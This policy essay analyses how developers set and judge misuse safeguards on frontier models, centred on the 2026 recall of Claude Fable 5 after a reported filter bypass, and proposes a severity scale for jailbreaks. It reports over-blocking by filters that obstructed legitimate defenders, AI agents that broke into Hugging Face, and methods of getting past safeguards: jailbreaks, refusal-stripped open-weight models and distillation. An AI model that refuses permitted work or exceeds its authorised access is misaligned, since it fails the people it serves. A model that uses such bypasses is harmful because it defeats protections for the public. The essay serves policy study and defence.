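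Google requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical levels. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted the misuse in question, and what other public models offer. If another company's model is equally capable and has few protections, Google may conclude that its own adds little risk. OpenAI allows similar reasoning but requires its safeguards to remain more protective than the other company's. Google sets no such limit, and admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, approves of several changes but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

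Developers have reason not to write into a policy how many hours of expert effort a model's filters must withstand, because testers differ in skill and a filter that took them ten hours to bypass last year may take one hour now. But without a set number, employees of the company that wants to sell the model decide whether its filters are good enough. A developer could avoid much of this problem by announcing the number before each round of testing.

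### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It explains that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

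The policy still includes some promises to delay, but they cover only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Even for those models, the promises apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risk. A model whose biological filters had failed wouldn't trigger any of them. Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections in any case, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

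Anthropic's reasoning about competition is stronger for developing a model than for releasing a dangerous ability to everyone. A company that stops training may fall behind for good, but one that restricts a finished model to vetted users can continue its research. It would lose some revenue, which matters because it has to pay for the next model.

If Anthropic justifies a decision mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, must both approve the report.

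### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on company policies of this kind, according to GovAI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. None of these laws specifies how hard a filter must be to bypass.

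In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Where the law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, a vague promise is easier to keep than an exact one. A developer that promised "at least 500 expert hours" could break the law by releasing a model after 400, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "sufficient" hours.

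Outside assessment is also expanding, but not mainly to test misuse filters. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors' first tasks, which mostly concern whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would detect this. None is to find a bypass that a terrorist could use. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro also reports, likewise concerns incidents that the state says showed a loss of control.

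### The cost of blocking too much

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its defenders needed to work out what the agents had done. The filters on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the defenders' attempts at reverse engineering as an attack and blocked them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

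This false positive happened during an emergency, to people with an obviously legitimate need, and a low average rate of wrongly blocked requests does little to help them. The filters did less harm here because the defenders found a substitute, but they also provided less protection because an attacker could have used it too. Blocking has the largest effects, both good and bad, when no open-weight model can do the job.

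A developer that blocks advanced security work should vet and approve hospitals, infrastructure operators and security teams before they need access, because a defender can't wait several days for approval during a break-in. It should also give them a way to reach a person quickly when a filter blocks their work. Approving these users in advance does create more accounts for an attacker to steal.

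More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They conceded that open models have "real and distinct risks", but claimed that these models also help people discover and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei disagreed that open models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. The Hugging Face case supports the companies' point about defenders, but it doesn't show whether an open model at Astra's level would help defenders more than attackers.

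### When limiting capability is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for GovAI, divide the ways of preventing misuse by when they take effect. Society can limit access to a capability, reduce the harm once someone misuses it, or punish the offender and help the victims afterwards. Limiting access tends to obstruct the most legitimate use, because it applies before anyone knows what a user intends. They therefore prefer the later measures where those are good enough, and think limits on capability are most justified when some or all of these conditions hold:

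- misuse would do especially serious harm;
- other measures don't work well enough alone;
- the developer can target the restriction without obstructing much legitimate use.

Dangerous biology fits all three conditions fairly well. A pandemic could kill millions, DNA screening has gaps, and few people need detailed help with pathogens. Filters mostly hinder the scientists who do need that help, but there are few enough of them to vet.

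The case for restriction is weaker for cyberattacks. The harm can be severe, but defenders can repair software and restore systems. Defenders also use many of the same skills as attackers, so a filter that reliably stopped attackers would probably stop many defenders too. This favours restricting only the most powerful functions, such as building working attacks against well-protected systems, and leaving ordinary security work unrestricted.

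### Using the time to adapt

Restricting a model only delays the spread of its abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should use the delay to prepare. She accepts that attackers will try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she doesn't think governments should therefore try to keep dangerous models out of people's hands indefinitely.

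Her reason is that each new leading model costs more to train, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium over time. Inspectors could watch the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

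Toner calls the period before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, infrastructure operators could improve their security during this period, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools. In biology, governments could expand DNA screening, monitor diseases better, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. She also supports modest delays to open releases and tests that reveal dangerous abilities early, because both lengthen the buffer.

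Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. That seems a serious problem in biology, since a government would struggle to build a new vaccine programme within a year. For AI that helps novices make known pathogens, she thought the buffer had already begun when she wrote, so much of it may be gone.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for cybersecurity. It describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders have an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI would make money if defenders bought its models, but the argument doesn't depend on whose models they use.

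A general release can shorten the buffer because it makes distillation easier. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one, and the new model can gain the abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for this training. In an internal test, attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against the original Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version with better protection. But a rival can also train on ordinary answers, which a developer can't hide from its customers. The risk of distillation is another reason to begin with vetted users when a model is well ahead of every open one.

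### Why open-weight release depends on capability

For a model whose weights anyone can download, only the "minutes" column of the decision table applies, because an attacker doesn't need to find a bypass if someone has already uploaded a version with the refusals removed. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. A Hugging Face search for the term that describes these versions returns more than 8,000 models.

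A developer that has released a model's weights can't ban users or send a patch to every copy. Mindgard told Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, that it had bypassed the safeguards on one of Moonshot's open-weight models, and has not heard back. A prompt reply might have improved the next model, but it couldn't have changed the copies people already had. Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo an open release, even if severe harm follows.

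The decision to release a model's weights depends almost entirely on the model's capabilities. A model clearly below the threshold is safe to release openly, and security teams like Hugging Face's would benefit. If a model is above the threshold, the developer should keep the weights closed, because stronger filters and user vetting aren't real options for an open release. The developer should also keep the weights closed when it can't rule out a dangerous capability. This rule is demanding, since that uncertainty may last for years.

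An open model also needs a larger margin. A hosted model's margin needs to cover only the improvements that might happen before the next test, because the developer can add safeguards then. An open model's margin has to cover everything people might do with the weights for as long as they are useful, including further training on dangerous material. In the invented example, 12 points were enough for six months. If better tools kept adding 7 points every six months, an open model would need a margin of 33 points to stay safe for two years, so a score of 40% would no longer be low enough.

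A developer can still reduce the capability itself by removing hazardous material from the training data, but then has to test whether someone could cheaply train the capability back in.

Google's framework gives the company more discretion, letting it relax the recommended security for a dangerous model's weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. The benefits could be real, but the same people would be judging both, and they couldn't reverse the release if they were wrong.

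A developer could also argue that a new open model adds little to those already available. This may be true of each release, yet the small increases can add up to a dangerous one. If six developers in turn each release a model that scores 5 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, attackers end up with a model that scores 30 points higher than the one they had at the start. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would show the whole increase.

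## Judging a bypass reported after release: the recall of Claude Fable 5

A developer that releases a model because its filters seem strong has to reconsider the release when someone reports a way past them. In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to do so three days after it released Claude Fable 5. The two sides argued mainly about whether the reported bypass gave access to anything dangerous, and less about whether someone had got past a filter.

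### From release to recall

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal bypass. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person. On that evidence, Fable 5 belonged in the "months" column of the release decision table, where general release is defensible even for a model above the threshold.

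Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from looking for. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night and at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

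The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, about two and a half weeks after suspending it.

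### The government's reasons

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not explain in his letter to Anthropic why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule he cited covers users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter restricted nearly all foreigners. It also expresses doubt that letting someone type questions into a model counts as exporting it.

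Officials gave fuller reasons to the press. One told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the government would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar account from David Sacks, a White House adviser. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Amodei reportedly argued on those calls that the bypass was narrow. Both accounts could be true, since someone who thinks a bypass is trivial has little reason to withdraw a product over it.

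In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other agencies had reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter doesn't require such a review.

The government had a reasonable case for asking Anthropic to pause while it investigated, even if the bypass later turned out to be worthless to an attacker. Anthropic itself considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so the public version depended on its filters, and somebody had got past part of them within three days. An official with one day to decide couldn't know whether the reported gap was the only one, and a cyberattack can be over before a patch arrives.

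It is harder to see why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders whom Anthropic already allowed to use many of the abilities that Fable 5's filters blocked, so a way past those filters gave them little. Officials may have objected to foreign partners having the model at all, but in that case the bypass wasn't the reason for including Mythos 5.

Anthropic may also have had a milder option than a shutdown. Its classifiers already diverted suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so it could perhaps have sent everything that looked like security work there for a few days. That would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing the model did.

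### What nobody outside has seen

Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public, and the company told reporters that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

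The government hasn't published its evaluation either. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the filters before and after Anthropic changed them. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong".

The most serious and least supported allegation is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor reported that the government suspected this. Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and that Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was right, attackers knew about the technique but may have gained nothing from it.

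Therefore, almost everything the public knows about what the bypass gave access to comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic chose. Moussouris's reading deserves weight because she has a long record in the field and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but one person's reading is a weak basis for settling the matter.

### Weaker models found the same flaws

According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 found some of these flaws. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris instead describes scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers produced through several manual steps. The exploit code and the test scripts may be the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack again.

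Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Kimi matters most because it is an open-weight model. If Anthropic is right, anyone who had downloaded it could have done everything in Amazon's report. The recall also left these capabilities on the market, because the order did not cover Opus 4.8.

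This is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic concludes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". But when every model can pass a test, the test can't show what the strongest one would do with a harder problem. To find out, someone would have to use the technique on code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and compare the results with Mythos 5's own. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test, though Anthropic or the government may have run one privately. Without one, an official could accept every result Anthropic published and still be worried. Amazon's priorities suggest the same concern. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that the most important job of these filters is to keep adversaries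 from doing "deep vulnerability research".

Outside security researchers mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote in a post, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do, which is to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could do the same. SANS, a security training organisation, counted 76 security leaders among the signatories and agreed with them that the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers.

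Moussouris says that her colleagues signed without having read the paper. The security blog flyingpenguin gave another reason for caution, which is that four of the signatories, including Moussouris, had also put their names to an April paper that presented Mythos as a step change in AI-driven attacks, whereas the June letter said that such models were not uniquely good. The letter's broader claim about the models is hard to reconcile with the April paper, though someone could consistently believe that Mythos is a step change and that this bypass gave no access to its new capabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was less forgiving than the signatories, calling Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos Preview and observing that its restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

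### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had reached only requests it had never considered dangerous. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin".

Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and requests above 60 could do real harm (these numbers are invented). A developer that blocks only requests above 60 has no safety margin, so a disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points lets through requests whose true scores are between 60 and 75. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead, the same disguise lets through only requests between 40 and 55. The user still gets an answer the filter should have blocked, but none of those requests could do real harm. A disguise that lowers scores by 50 points would let harmful requests through at either setting.

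Anthropic sorts bypasses by how far they reach. A minor bypass reaches only the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, while "narrow harmful" and universal bypasses reach dangerous help. Anthropic classified every bypass of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

A wide margin forbids more requests that hardly matter, so testers will find more bypasses that hardly matter, and each one can produce the same headline as a serious one. Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model. The public could easily take a bypass within that margin as a sign that the filters were unusually weak.

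The margin is also hard to place when the danger depends on the answer. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block |
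| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many, but block a large share as the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistakes |

Two of these categories include finding a flaw, and they differ in whether other models could have found it. A classifier that sees only a request and some code can't distinguish the two, because nobody yet knows what flaws the code contains. A technique that gets the model to look for flaws that are easy to find might therefore also get it to look for hard ones. Further checks on the answer might catch the hard ones, but that would require judging what every other model could have found.

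### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so we can't infer from it how well the classifier would block new variations.

The fix also could not take the demonstrated ability away from attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic said in its first statement, quoted in New Kerala (2026), that other public models could find them without any bypass. The new classifier is worth having only if the technique might have given attackers access to further capabilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

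But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate for these false positives. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but the extra false positives bear out the rest of her prediction. After Fable 5 returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

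Fable 5 was already blocking many requests before this. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says its launch filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, and reports that the question "What is protein?" was routed to the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals count as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

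Anthropic has since reversed some of this. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In September it released Fable 5.1, which lets every user look for flaws in source code. Anthropic kept a wide margin around more dangerous requests because the new model is better at hacking. Even so, it says Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch. So within three months of the recall, Anthropic was openly offering much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get. Either the original block was never necessary, or the baseline had risen enough by September that it no longer was. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that the block was already close to unnecessary in June.

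### A draft scale for severity

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed way of saying how bad a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one before. The score comes from four questions:

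- Capability gain: how far does the bypass take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work?
- Ease of weaponization: once someone knows the technique, how much effort and skill with AI models do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

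If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, which makes a rule of the argument that bypassing a harmless model's filters adds no risk. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. That level can be raised but not lowered. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a bypass that becomes worse when combined with others.

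Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline affects the score. If someone had bypassed a model's filters at that time and the model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the bypass severe. If someone did the same today and the model gave the same answer, the capability gain would be zero and the bypass would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

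The scale would have made the June dispute clearer but wouldn't have settled it. The table below is a reconstruction of how each side might have scored Amazon's bypass. Neither side has published such a score.

| | On Anthropic's account | On a worried official's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0 | Possibly high, if the technique also finds flaws that only Mythos can |
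| Breadth | Irrelevant | Unknown, but it worked on more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Irrelevant | Moderate, because it took manual steps |
| Discoverability | Irrelevant | High once the press had described it |

The disagreement is only about the first row. Two people using the scale would at least have seen that they needed to test the technique on harder code, and could have stopped arguing about whether to call it a jailbreak.

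### Where the scale is weak

Because of the gate at zero, a bypass's score depends heavily on the baseline, and people can disagree about what belongs in it. Anthropic compares a bypass with widely available tools, "including other, weaker AI models", and several of the models in its comparison were its own. If a developer counts its earlier releases in the baseline, a careless earlier release can lower the severity of a new bypass. An attacker who uses GPT-5.5 also risks detection, unlike one who uses a downloaded model. The comparison with Kimi avoids both objections, and it would be sensible to let a bypass score zero only when an open-weight model can provide the same help.

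Anthropic also plans to use the scale to decide its own responses, so it will be scoring bypasses of its own products. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but only after the first score. A company that wanted a low result would choose a generous baseline at the start. In June, Anthropic had a model to put back on sale, and the zero came from its own tests. Those tests may well have been accurate, but CAISI or the AI Security Institute could have repeated them and published the results. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* described the bypass as minor at most, with the caveat that this judgment rested on very limited knowledge, and described Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

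Adding the scores can hide a very high score on one question. Suppose each question gets a score from 0 to 4. One bypass gives experts a devastating new ability against a single type of target, takes some skill to use, and is known only to its finder. It scores 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Another saves a little time on a couple of routine tasks and is moderately easy to find and use. It scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Most people would want a much faster response to the first. Adding the scores would make sense if each point multiplied the risk by the same factor, but nobody has measured whether a point of discoverability is worth as much as a point of capability. Whoever does the scoring can correct the error by raising the level, but only if they notice it and want to.

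Discoverability is also the least stable of the four scores. A bypass that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, but the score can jump to the maximum within hours once the technique is public. Amazon's technique went from a private report to newspaper articles within a few days. A developer would do better to work out the level twice, once with the current score and once as if the technique were already public, and prepare for the second result.

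Anthropic is vague about how it will respond at most severity levels. For the most severe bypasses, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. But its example of such a bypass is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then even a day's delay might be too long.

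The scale also depends on people reporting what they find. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned after the recall that companies might become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. Researchers could also become less willing to report bypasses if reporting a minor one can make a product unavailable to everyone for weeks. An agreed scale would help with this only if governments also used it to decide when not to act. Herzog welcomed Anthropic's draft as a "first structure" for severity and response, so the company whose report led to the recall at least supports the idea.

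### What a biological scale would need

The draft covers only cyberattacks, and extending it to biology would take more work on the four questions than replacing "cyber" with "biological." Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that the model's biology filters also have a safety margin, so a bypass could get answers that fall within the margin without getting dangerous help.

On a biological scale, the capability gain score would have to count help to novices. The cyber version gives its highest score to a bypass that produces expert-level work or speeds up experts, and rates help that only novices can use as less serious. In biology, the developers' lower thresholds cover help to novices. A biological scale could score help to novices and experts separately and use the higher score.

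On a biological scale, the gate at zero would need stricter evidence. Anthropic could give other models the same code and see whether they found the same flaws. In biology, checking whether an answer would work is slow and could itself be dangerous. Experts could compare the answer with one from an open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed, but they would be judging text, not laboratory results. A finding of "no demonstrated gain" would often mean only that nobody had been able to measure one. Assessors should stop at zero only when someone has shown that the same help is available elsewhere, and should otherwise treat the gain as unknown and keep scoring.

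Breadth would also mean something different for biological weapons. A hacker can profit from one technique that works on a thousand targets, but someone making a biological weapon needs help with many stages of one project, so the useful measure is how much of a single route to a weapon the bypass covers. Ease of weaponization would have to include the laboratory work that remains after the model has answered, which is most of the work in biology.

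The Log4Shell example applies only partly to biology. Its severity fell to zero because attackers no longer needed the model to find the flaw and because defenders had learned to detect and repair it. Dangerous biological knowledge can spread to every open-weight model without anyone becoming less vulnerable to the pathogen. A biological bypass could then fall to the lowest level on the scale while the danger to the public was higher than ever. The score would correctly measure how much danger the bypass added, but a biological scale would need to report the total danger separately so that nobody took a zero to mean that people were safe.
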